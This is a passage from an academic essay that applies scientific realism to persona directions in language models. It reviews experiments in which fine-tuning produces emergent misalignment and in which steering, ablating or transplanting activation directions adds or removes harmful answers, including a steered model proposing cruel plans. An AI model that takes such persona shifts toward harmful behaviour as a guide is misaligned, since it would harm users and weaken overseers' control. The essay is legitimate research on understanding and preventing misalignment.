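Nadaf's candidate is a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions. The model first writes an answer under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then passes the same text through the model twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. Since the text is identical, the difference in activations can only come from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, the main differences spanned a four-dimensional subspace.

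The four subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, against less than 0.001 for random subspaces of the same size. Their common core overlapped by only 0.18 with a subspace built from differences in writing style, so the core reflects more than style. Nadaf defined it before any of the fine-tuning it was meant to explain.

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) instead take their directions from already misaligned models. They subtract the average activation on aligned responses from the average on misaligned ones. To test whether such a direction can cause misalignment, they transplant it into a model that shares only its pre-training with the source.

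The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the two studies used different questions and judges.

| Intervention | Without it | With it | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace during fine-tuning (Nadaf) | 27.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Removing it after fine-tuning (Nadaf) | 27.7 | about a third lower | no lower |
| Adding it to the original model (Nadaf) | 0.0 | up to 45.4 | no misalignment |
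| Removing the model's own direction after fine-tuning (Drake and Eberstadt) | 21.4 | 9.8 | about 22 |
| Transplanting a direction (Drake and Eberstadt) | 0.55 | 3.55 | 0.90 |
| Subtracting the direction during fine-tuning (Drake and Eberstadt) | 24.2 | 49.7 | 15.5 to 19.4 |

The first row is the most striking. Misaligned answers appeared in 58 of Nadaf's 83 groups of questions without the intervention, and in none with the subspace removed. The direction hypothesis about insecure code predicted this kind of result, since it implies that removing one internal change should reduce harm on many subjects together. If the model had instead learned a separate bad habit for each subject, there would be no reason to expect this result.

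But the model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was trained on, where the share of answers showing the trained behaviour fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the ability to represent a bad character, or any character at all, rather than a specific tendency to misalignment. The subspace overlaps considerably with the Assistant Axis, but removing only the part at right angles to that axis still gave 0% misaligned answers, so the overlap does not explain the result.

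After fine-tuning, removing the subspace helped much less. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation also only partly worked. When they ablated the direction at every layer, the rate fell further, to 3.1%, but the answers became less coherent. Later layers may partly restore what researchers remove at an earlier one, or the fine-tuned model may have other ways of producing harmful answers. Capping activations along the Assistant Axis also left many harmful answers in place.

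Nadaf tried to remove the subspace permanently by editing the weights of a misaligned model. The edited model became misaligned again at the same dose of steering as the unedited one, and about 97% of the newly measured structure lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to clear. A low rate of harmful answers after such an edit could therefore mean that the tendency is merely harder to see.

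The last row of the table seems to show the opposite of the first. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the direction during fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and the rate of misaligned answers doubled. Their explanation is that the subtraction made the training examples harder to fit, so training strengthened the direction to compensate, and the extra strength remained when the subtraction stopped. Chen and colleagues did the reverse when they added a direction to prevent a trait. Nadaf's removal leaves nothing along the subspace for training to strengthen, which may be why its effect differed.

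A persona description would not have predicted any of this, because the training examples give the same evidence about their author's character whether researchers add, subtract or remove a direction. The doubling is still good evidence that training uses the direction, because subtracting random directions did not have this effect.

The method of fine-tuning also matters. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, whereas low-rank adaptation leaves them fixed and trains a small set of added weights. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter chat model on insecure code, low-rank adaptation produced 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning produced 0.3%. Someone who reasons that insecure code reveals a malicious author has no reason to expect this difference. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, produced about 22% misaligned answers.

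Low-rank adaptation on insecure code moved the model's activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers derived the direction from the same low-rank models they then measured. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved activations away from it. Still, measuring activations separated outcomes that fall under the same persona description.

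### One direction or several?

If "malicious" corresponds to a single direction, different kinds of harmful training should all move a model along it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found support for this by using a direction extracted from one misaligned model to remove much of the misalignment from models trained on other datasets.

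Nadaf likewise found that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous extreme-sports advice moved the activations in nearly the same direction. The similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

Drake and Eberstadt got a different result when they took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and ablated it in a model trained on bad medical advice. The misalignment remained, even though ablating the second model's own direction had halved it. Directions from different datasets also had low similarity, from 0.03 for code and finance to 0.27 for code and medicine. Directions from repeated training on the same code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between training runs does not explain the low similarity across datasets.

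Some of the conflict comes from how they measure similarity. Drake and Eberstadt first apply whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Suppose activations vary ten times as much along the first coordinate as along the second. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 99/101, or 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), and these are at right angles. The directions originally looked similar only because of the first coordinate's larger scale.

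Whitening reduced the similarity between the directions for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. Whitened similarity may be the better measure of whether two directions have something distinctive in common, but ordinary similarity is more relevant for predicting the effect of an ablation, because ablation acts on the unwhitened activations.

We can work out how much a borrowed direction should remove. Suppose training has moved a model by one unit along its own direction w, and a researcher ablates another direction u. If c is the ordinary cosine similarity between u and w, the ablation takes away c units along u. Those c units contribute c² to the position along w, so the position falls from 1 to

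1 − c²

With a similarity of 0.90, the ablation removes 81% of the movement. With 0.57 it removes 32%, and with 0.27 only 7%. Two directions can therefore be far more alike than chance would allow while one is nearly useless for ablating the other. (The calculation concerns only the position along w. The rate of harmful answers need not fall in proportion.)

Nadaf measures how fine-tuning moves the model's average activations, while Drake and Eberstadt measure how misaligned responses differ from aligned ones within a fine-tuned model. Nadaf's three models were all trained on bad advice with the same method. In their failed ablation, Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from a model trained on code with low-rank adaptation and ablated it in a model trained on medical advice with full fine-tuning. It is quite possible that several kinds of bad advice share a direction that insecure code only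 partly uses.

To settle this, someone would have to ablate every direction in every model, using the same fine-tuning method and the same set of questions. Until then, the evidence favours several directions with a common part over a single direction for malice. A selective realist can accept this, but then the word "malicious" covers partly separate internal changes, and a forecaster who uses it will sometimes wrongly expect them to occur together.

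### Explanations without a malicious character

Emergent misalignment might also occur because fine-tuning undoes some of the model's post-training and makes it behave more like the base model, without any shift to a bad character. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring movement back towards the base model separately from movement along the persona direction.

All the chat models fine-tuned on code moved strongly towards the base model, with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.80, for both secure and insecure code and both training methods. But only the models trained on insecure code by low-rank adaptation moved towards the persona direction, and only these became noticeably misaligned. Moving towards the base model is therefore not enough to cause the misalignment.

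In these measurements, the movement towards the persona direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with the total movement, so it made up only roughly 1% (0.11²) of the total squared length. The movement towards the base model made up 56% to 64%. The persona direction therefore describes little of what fine-tuning did to the model. At most, it picks out the part that mattered for misalignment.

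Another explanation is feature overlap. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, but then the features cannot all be at right angles. If a feature for insecure code has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a feature for toxic speech, moving an activation 10 units along the first also moves it 3 units along the second. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi et al., 2026) argues that training data cause emergent misalignment when their features lie close to toxic ones.

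This account doesn't require a character, but it doesn't rule one out. The features may be close together because the same kinds of people, or the same kinds of fictional characters, write both insecure code and toxic speech. The persona description would then explain why the features are close, and their closeness would explain why the harm spreads. If the features are close for an unrelated reason, such as shared vocabulary, the character doesn't help explain the spread.

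Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of four datasets poses a problem for a simple version of the character account. They had a model rate how explicitly harmful each dataset was, and they measured misalignment after full fine-tuning.

| Training data | Explicit harm (0–100) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
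| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

If the model inferred a malicious author from the examples, the most openly harmful examples should have the largest effect. But the effect declines for examples more openly harmful than the medical advice. A defender of the character account could reply that someone who recommends dangerous sports is reckless, while someone who gives subtly wrong medical advice is deceitful. That reply is plausible, but it came after the results. Each dataset and model pair also had only one training run.

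*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. Models from four families answered a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 characters, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest rating 73% of the time, up from 19%, compared with 48% after training on secure code.

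The characters also became less consistent. The study measures consistency as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers, and this fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code. It fell by 60% after training on secure code, so fine-tuning on either kind of code causes most of the drop. Lost ability alone does not explain this, because none of the models showed a clear drop on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes when it had to look up numbers in a table and reply in the same format.

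If the fine-tuned models had become a malicious character, they should answer the moral questionnaire as the original models do when they play one. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness in that role. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated care and fairness highly, along with nearly everything else. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning merely selected one of the toxic characters the study tried. But a deceitful character might also claim to value fairness, and the earlier experiments showed that questionnaire answers predict models' behavior poorly.

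The internal evidence for collapse is modest. In Qwen3, the effective number of dimensions across characters fell 7 percentage points more at the final layer after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference was about half a point. The measure also stays the same if every character shifts equally in a dark direction, so collapse and a shift towards harm could happen together, as the study notes.

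No experiment has yet changed either the persona direction or the boundaries between characters while holding the other fixed. The study suggests adding a training objective that keeps the various characters' answers as they were. If the assistant still became misaligned, the collapse of those boundaries would be a side effect. If it did not, the persona direction might be a symptom of the collapse.

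### Side effects, words and choices

Interventions rarely change only one trait. *PERSONA* steered Qwen 2.5-7B along directions for both ends of each Big Five trait, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. The score for carelessness rose from 2.8 to 83.8 at the standard strength, while the score for self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, even at double strength. Steering could hardly increase dependability or calmness because the answers already showed so much of both.

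The directions also overlap. Those for "nervous" and "careless" are positively related, perhaps because texts about anxious people often mention lapses of attention. *PERSONA* treats the resulting side effects as predictable, and someone who wants to control a model can correct for them. They matter more to a realist, because if steering towards nervousness also makes the model careless, its success does not show that the model has a separate trait of nervousness.

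The effect of steering also depended heavily on the layer. Steering towards carelessness gave a score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. Failure to steer a model towards a trait at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the trait.

Nearly all of these experiments measure what a model writes about hypothetical situations, and a direction could change the tone of an answer without changing what the model would do. The steered version of Gemma 3 that gave 62% misaligned answers described itself as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, but it sometimes added that the plans were only hypothetical. A model that was only playing a harmful character would give similar answers.

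*Persona Vectors in Games* extends steering to strategic behaviour, where researchers can score a model's move separately from the reasons it gives. They can therefore test whether adding the altruism direction changes the model's decisions, such as how much money it gives away, or only how much it talks about generosity. Studies of emergent misalignment could draw the same distinction, for example by giving fine-tuned models tasks in which harming someone requires a series of actions.

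### Partly necessary and partly sufficient

A direction is sufficient for misalignment if adding it produces harmful answers, and necessary if removing it eliminates them. The experiments support weaker forms of both sufficiency and necessity.

Adding a direction shows that the direction can cause harmful answers. It doesn't show that the direction causes them in a fine-tuned model, since a large artificial change could work in a way that training never does. The transplant is more informative in one respect, because the direction came from one model and affected another. But the effect was small. Over three training runs, an average of 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

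If removing a direction reduces misalignment and removing a random one does not, the fine-tuned model was using that direction. The size of the reduction does not measure the direction's share of the cause, so the 54% reduction from removing Drake and Eberstadt's direction does not mean that it was responsible for 54% of the misalignment. If a model has two routes to a harmful answer and either is enough, blocking one changes nothing, even though the model was using both. If the model needs both routes, blocking either one removes all the harm, and the two shares would add up to 200%.

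The evidence is strongest when adding and removing the same direction or subspace have opposite effects, and when researchers chose it before the fine-tuning. Nadaf's subspace meets both conditions in one model. Choosing it in advance answers much of Stanford's objection about hindsight, since nobody could have picked it to match the result. By Hacking's standard, the subspace is a good candidate for something real. The transplant comes close to his example of electrons used as tools, because researchers use a direction from one model to find out what another can represent.

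The experiments provide much weaker evidence about which character, if any, the subspace represents. Nadaf's prompts described a reckless speaker and a cautious one, but not a malicious one. Adding the subspace still produced answers that a judge classed as broadly misaligned. The judge's score does not distinguish intended harm from harm the speaker fails to prevent. The result therefore does not favour "malicious" over "careless", and both descriptions had predicted harm after training on insecure code.

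A further experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. Researchers could build one subspace from prompts about a malicious but meticulous speaker and another from prompts about a kind but careless one, then remove each separately during fine-tuning. If "malicious" is the better description, removing the malicious-speaker subspace should prevent deliberate deception and cruelty, while removing the careless-speaker subspace should mainly prevent mistakes. If both removals had the same effect, the interventions would support only what the two descriptions have in common.

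## Structural realism: what structure is left and whether it can be identified

Suppose both removals had the same effect, so that nothing favoured "malicious" over "careless". A realist could still hold that harmful fine-tuning changes something inside the model, and that this something is related in definite ways to the training data and the answers, without claiming to know what it is. John Worrall proposed this kind of position for physics in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), he wanted to accept both the argument from success and the argument from abandoned theories.

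Like Poincaré, he used Fresnel's account of reflected light as his main example. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, Fresnel's equation (ignoring the sign) is

reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

where i and r are the angles that the beam makes with the perpendicular, outside and inside the glass. In ordinary glass, a beam arriving at 30° bends to about 19.5°, so the ratio is sin 10.5° / sin 49.5° ≈ 0.24. Fresnel thought that the amplitude was the distance that particles of a solid ether swing. In Maxwell's theory it is the strength of an electric field, and nothing solid swings. The ratio is 0.24 on either theory. Worrall called the continuity "one of form or structure, not of content". He concluded that we should believe what a theory implies about how quantities depend on each other, and suspend judgement on what the quantities are.

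The structure that survives a change of theory can also be a classification rather than an equation. Chemists who believed in phlogiston classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, and smelting as its reverse. Oxygen chemistry kept that classification. Similarly, the label "malicious" might correctly group harmful answers about health with harmful answers about money, even if it doesn't accurately describe anything in the model.

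### Replacing trait words with variables

Frank Ramsey devised a way to state a theory's structure without its theoretical vocabulary. This is a small theory about a persona:

(T) Training on insecure code makes a model malicious, and malicious models give harmful advice about health and money.

We can observe the training data and the advice, but not the malice. Ramsey's method replaces the unobservable term with a variable and asserts that something fits it:

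(R) There is a property X such that training a model on insecure code gives it X, and models with X give harmful advice about health and money.

In general, a theory T(t₁, …, tₙ; o₁, …, oₘ) with theoretical terms t and observational terms o becomes

∃u₁ … ∃uₙ T(u₁, …, uₙ; o₁, …, oₘ)

where ∃u means "there is some u such that". Philosophers call the result the theory's Ramsey sentence. It has exactly the same observable consequences as the theory. It also goes further than instrumentalism, because it asserts that X exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related use of the method to define theoretical words, on which "electron" means whatever plays the role that electron theory describes. "Malice" would then mean whatever plays the role of X.

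If we replace "malicious" with "careless" in T, the Ramsey sentence stays the same. A structural realist therefore doesn't need to choose between the two words until someone adds a claim that distinguishes them, such as that models with X conceal the danger.

R also follows from T and yields the same predictions, so the Vickers-Alai test seems to permit belief in R alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alai denies that the test makes every hypothesis dispensable in this way. A more basic problem is that R may assert hardly anything.

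### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that science can reveal only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge would be nearly empty, because any collection with enough members has some relation with the required structure.

Four objects of any kind form 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs, and logicians treat a relation as the set of pairs that stand in it. Each pair can be in the set or not, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among the four objects, covering every possible pattern. If someone claims only that some relation arranges four internal states of a model in a line, the same is true of any four objects. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman concluded in 1985 that on Russell's view "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many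 things there are.

R has the same weakness. Let X be the set of all models trained on insecure code. Every such model belongs to X by definition, so the first half of R is true. The second half is true if these models give harmful advice. So R is true whenever the generalisation about advice is true, and a realist who believes only R believes nothing that an instrumentalist would reject.

Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi answered in 2006 that structural realists may require the properties to be natural or causally significant. This helps with R. If X must cause the harmful advice, the set of trained models no longer qualifies, because being on a list of models doesn't cause anything. Demopoulos objects that a theory can make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Dewar argues in *Ramsey equivalence* (2017) that even with such a restriction on properties, the Ramsey sentence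 would be an implausible statement of a theory's structure. James Ladyman and Don Ross instead avoid the objection by refusing to treat relations as mere sets and taking structure to include what would happen under other conditions.

Researchers who study language models don't have to settle this dispute, because they can specify the relation they mean, such as "the distance between average activations at layer 20" or "the change in harmful answers when we remove this direction". A claim about either relation can turn out false. But such a claim is no longer purely structural, since it also depends on what a layer is or which answers count as harmful.

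### Three kinds of structure

For personas, "structure" could mean a single direction, a subspace or the pattern of relations among personas.

If malice is one direction, a single number per response should be enough to make every prediction we make by calling a model "malicious". Every kind of harmful training should move a model along that direction, and ablating it should reduce the harm from all of them. The interventions only partly supported this, since directions from different training sets often differed.

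If malice is a subspace, the choice of axes within it is arbitrary. Two datasets could then produce directions at right angles, both inside the subspace. Removing only one of these directions would leave harm that removing the whole subspace would prevent.

If effects also add up within a subspace, steering with two trait directions at once should produce both traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tested this on all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In 64 pairs, both traits appeared about as strongly as when steered alone. In 67, one trait appeared and the other fell by more than 20 points out of 100, and in 40, both fell by that much. Some of these failures may come from steering the model too hard, because the researchers added each direction at full strength. If the two directions have equal length and are at right angles, the combined push is about 1.4 times as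 large as a single one.

The pattern of relations consists of the distances and angles between personas, regardless of their coordinates. Suppose a second model arranges the consultant, reviewer, ghost and bard as in the earlier invented example, but rotated by 90°.

| Role | First model | Second model | Position along (0.6, 0.8), first model | Position along (0.6, 0.8), second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
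| Consultant | (10, 5) | (−5, 10) | 10 | 5 |
| Reviewer | (2, 11) | (−11, 2) | 10 | −5 |
| Ghost | (−2, −11) | (11, −2) | −10 | 5 |
| Bard | (−10, −5) | (5, −10) | −10 | −5 |

All the distances between roles are the same in both models. For example, the consultant is 10 units from the reviewer and 20 from the ghost. But the direction (0.6, 0.8), which separated the consultant and reviewer from the ghost and bard in the first model, now groups the consultant with the ghost. A realist about the pattern can make the risky prediction that a jester's distances from three of these roles, measured in the first model, will be the same in the second. In two dimensions, those three distances fix the jester's position.

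This third sense is closest to Worrall's because it concerns relations between things. Someone who believes in a direction for malice believes in a particular internal feature, much as Boltzmann believed in atoms, so selective realism describes that position better.

### Why separating the roles is easy

Newman's objection has a parallel in activation space. Suppose a researcher labels each of n roles +1 or −1 and looks for a direction w and a number b such that

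w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every role i, where xᵢ is the role's average activation and yᵢ its label. If she succeeds, the plane w · x + b = 0 has all the +1 roles on one side and all the −1 roles on the other. With d numbers in each activation, w and b contain d + 1 unknowns, and each role supplies one equation. As long as n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution for every possible labelling.

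For example, three roles in two dimensions give three equations with three unknowns. With the first model's activations, labelling the consultant and ghost +1 and the reviewer −1 gives the solution w = (0.16, −0.12) and b = 0. The other seven labellings have solutions too. Adding the bard makes four roles, one more than d + 1, and 14 of the 16 labellings still work. The other two put the consultant and bard on one side and the reviewer and ghost on the other. No line can separate these pairs, because both have the same midpoint, (0, 0).

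Lu and colleagues' 275 roles are far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in their models. If the roles' averages are in general position, a plane can therefore separate the roles under any of the 2²⁷⁵ (about 6 × 10⁸²) ways of giving them two labels, even if the labels mark whether a role's name has an even or odd number of letters. Finding a direction that perfectly separates 275 kind and unkind roles is thus not a discovery in itself.

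The pattern of relations has the same algebraic problem if researchers fit a linear map before measuring the distances. They can solve one set of equations for each coordinate to get a map that sends the 275 roles to any arrangement they like. Distances between the original activations don't have this problem, because researchers measure them without fitting a map.

The researcher could test w on new cases by finding it from 200 of the roles and then trying it on the other 75. A direction for names with an even number of letters should classify about half of them correctly, give or take 6 percentage points, while a direction for kindness should do much better if the models represent kindness consistently. Principal component analysis also gives the researcher less freedom, because it does not use the labels. An intervention can further test whether a direction affects behavior, since there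 is no reason to expect that steering along the even-lettered direction would make a model kinder.

### Different vectors, the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that we can't tell from the effects of steering which vector a trait corresponds to, because infinitely many vectors have the same effects.

Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If a researcher adds αv to the activation at one layer, where α is the strength of steering, the logits change by roughly

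αJv

Here J is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each token and a column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that number increases. Now suppose that J sends some other vector v₀ to zero, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ changes the logits just as steering with v does. We can multiply v₀ by any number, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

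For example, suppose activations have three coordinates and J keeps the first two and discards the third. The vectors v = (1, 0, 0) and v′ = (1, 0, 5) both change the output by (α, 0). Their cosine similarity is 1/√26, or about 0.20, so a researcher who looked only at the angle between them would think they were largely unrelated. Two vectors with the same effect can even point in nearly opposite directions. The cosine similarity between (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) is −24/26, or about −0.92.

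Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the later layers are smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough for different personas to produce distinguishable activations, and that J is not zero for typical prompts, so steering has some effect. Their proof also needs J to send some non-zero vector to zero, which these assumptions don't guarantee. A vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and an activation has only a few thousand numbers, so J could in principle send every non-zero vector to a non-zero result, in which case v would be unique.

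They argue that real models register far fewer. In the activations from 200 prompts, they found noticeable variation in only 57 to 63 of Llama 3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions, and in 116 to 139 of the 2,048 they list for Qwen 2.5-3B. But this shows only where activations vary, and they acknowledge that they have not verified that those variations are the ones that affect the output. The sample also limits the count, because 200 activations, one per prompt if that is how they sampled, can't vary in more than 199 dimensions.

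J also depends on the prompt. If a second prompt's J kept the first and third coordinates, v would change the output by (α, 0) and v′ by (α, 5α), so the researcher could tell the two vectors apart. They are equivalent only if J maps their difference to zero for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath think that J maps many of the same directions to zero across prompts because the weights determine those directions, but they don't measure how many.

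Their experiments support a weaker conclusion than the theorem. They steered both models towards five traits, including formality and politeness, first with v and then with v plus a random vector at right angles to it. Automatic classifiers scored the answers to 100 held-out prompts. The average difference between the two conditions was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. These small differences mean little unless v changes the scores by much more, and they report no effect size for v against no steering. In a further test on varied prompts, some differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but more variable scores would normally make the figure smaller, since it is divided by the standard deviation.

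Adding the random vector shifted the logits by 54% to 105% as much as v had, so J does not send these vectors to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this shift was smaller than the difference between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length. In Qwen, it was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large. But replacing v with a vector of the same length at right angles to it changes the activation √2 times as much as adding that vector does. If all directions had similar effects on the logits, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the Qwen result is not evidence that some directions have no effect on the logits.

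The experiments therefore show that different outputs can have similar trait scores. This is still a serious problem for anyone validating a direction by its trait score alone, because many other vectors would pass the same test.

A researcher needs a further constraint to make v unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath name sparsity, invariance across environments and independence between the underlying traits, but test none of them. In the example, sparsity would select (1, 0, 0) from the vectors (1, 0, β) because it has the fewest non-zero entries. But a different choice of coordinates could make another vector the sparsest, so the researcher needs some reason to think these coordinates matter in the model. Melia and Saatsi's appeal to natural properties raises the same difficulty.

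### Reading, adding and removing

The theorem concerns vectors that researchers add, and it doesn't apply to reading, which means measuring an activation's position along a direction. For example, the activations (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both lie 2 units along v, but along v′, after dividing by its length, they lie 0.39 and 1.37 units. So v and v′ give different readings although they steer identically.

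Subtracting average activations is a form of reading, and it gives a unique result for a given set of responses. If the average difference between kind and unkind responses is (1, 0, 5), then v′ correctly describes how the activations differ, even though the third coordinate has no effect on the output. Successful reading is evidence about which internal states accompany a persona, while successful steering is evidence about which changes affect the answers. Saying that the model uses a direction involves claims of both kinds.

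Ablation combines the two, because the amount it removes depends on the reading. Removing the part of (2, 1, 0) along v leaves (0, 1, 0), which changes the output from (2, 1) to (0, 1). Removing the part along v′ leaves about (1.92, 1, −0.38), which hardly changes the output. Ablation can therefore distinguish vectors that are interchangeable for steering, although it could not distinguish v from v′ if the third coordinate were always five times the first. The ablation results for emergent misalignment are thus better evidence for a particular direction or subspace than equally successful steering would be.

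### What persists

Worrall trusted Fresnel's equations because they survived into Maxwell's theory. Boltzmann had pointed out in 1901 that equations deserve no special trust unless they survive, since the record of abandoned theories counts against them too. A structural realist about personas likewise has to show that some structure survives.

The comparison with physics is imperfect because Fresnel and Maxwell described the same light, while two language models are different objects. A description of a direction in one model may still be true even if the direction has no counterpart in another. Theory change in physics is more like a change in how researchers describe a single model, for example from subtracted averages to the features of a sparse autoencoder. A description's survival across models instead shows how far it generalises, which a forecaster needs to know when a new model comes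 out.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* compares Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 53 traits. It calls a trait "natural" if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 for it without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is "steerable" if it starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points, and "intractable" if steering doesn't work.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
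|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversation (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and personality (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

(The figures for gpt-oss-20b omit "evil", because the model refused to produce examples of it.)

The same six clinical traits, such as empathy and trustworthiness, are natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged 7 of the 17 clinical traits desirable, including all six of these. The overlap may exist only because both developers wanted a helpful assistant. Two models could meet that aim with quite different internal arrangements, and the labels come from judged answers, which don't show the angles between directions. A high starting score also leaves little room for improvement, so a trait can be labelled "natural"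 even if its direction would work well in a model with less of the trait.

General style and personality differ most. Qwen3-8B could be steered towards 16 of the 19 traits, but gpt-oss-20b towards only 7. The study treats this contrast as exploratory because the models also differ in family, size and post-training, and gpt-oss-20b judged the answers of both. It also had no random-vector controls, so some of the gains may not be specific to the traits. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b. These depths are fairly similar, but a forecaster can't carry over either a layer number or a direction from one model to the other.

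Within one model, directions can be compared between training stages, and the non-identifiability result helps the realist here. Early directions in OLMo-3 steered the finished model even though they were not very similar to the late ones. As v and v′ show, directions with low similarity can have a common effect, so the effect may have lasted while the measured direction changed. Between models with separate activation spaces, the best candidate for shared structure is the pattern of relations among roles. The order of roles along the first component was nearly the same in three models, though the later components agreed less well.

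However, a pattern of distances may not be enough to make a forecast. In the example with four roles, swapping the consultant with the bard and the reviewer with the ghost leaves every distance unchanged, so someone who knew only the distances in a new model could not tell which point was the consultant and which the bard. To find out, they would have to read what the model writes in each role and describe it.

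## Competing interpretations: whether directions can replace the human-like character

If we can label a model's personas only after reading and describing its answers, we still rely on descriptions. Most persona directions also depend on trait words for their prompts, scoring and names. A critic can therefore object that selective realists never gave up the human-like character, because they need it to find the directions and work out what each one does.

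The objection matters most for prediction. The numbers that make up a direction do not indicate which unrelated answers will change after training on insecure code. The word "malicious" led the forecaster to expect harm where there is someone to hurt. If that expectation comes true, the human-like content contributed to a successful prediction, which makes it a working posit by the selective realist's own standard.

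Marks and colleagues turn this use of character into a rule. They ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and predict that training a model to output y in response to x will make the assistant more like that character. In one of their examples, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. A person writing in 1880 would have used the old names and counted 38 states, whereas trait words such as "kind" or "careless" do not connect bird names with the number of states.

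The Vickers-Alai test is whether a weaker assumption would have been enough, and for the birds it probably would. Documents that use the old names also tend to mention 38 states, so the forecaster needs to assume only that training shifted the model towards nineteenth-century text, and nothing about the person who writes it. Insecure code is a harder case for the selective realist. Hidden security holes and bad advice about headaches probably seldom occur in the same documents, and the obvious link between them is a motive that one person could have for both. Unless the two are close together in the model for some unrelated reason, the character contributes more to the prediction here than it does with the birds.

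### Labels as a means of discovery

A selective realist can reply that labels can help researchers find something without being part of what they find. August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but the snake is not part of that structure. In the same way, the label "malicious" might lead researchers to a direction that would exist under any other name.

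Researchers can also find directions without trait words. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model completed. From these choices they calculated a score for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activations at the end of the task prompt. On held-out tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. In Gemma, they then added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. The probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest steering away from it to 0.99 with the strongest steering towards it. Random directions had no effect. Like the training, this test used no trait words, because it measured the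 model's choices.

The reply is right about existence but less convincing about content. Chemists could test the structure of benzene without mentioning snakes, but a judge who scores steered answers for malice uses the disputed word in the test itself. The choice of label can also affect what researchers find. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) mentions research on a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Labelling the squares as black or white gave very different results from labelling them as "mine" or "the opponent's" from the view of the player about to move. A black disc belongs to that player on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so the directions for "mine" and "black" are different.

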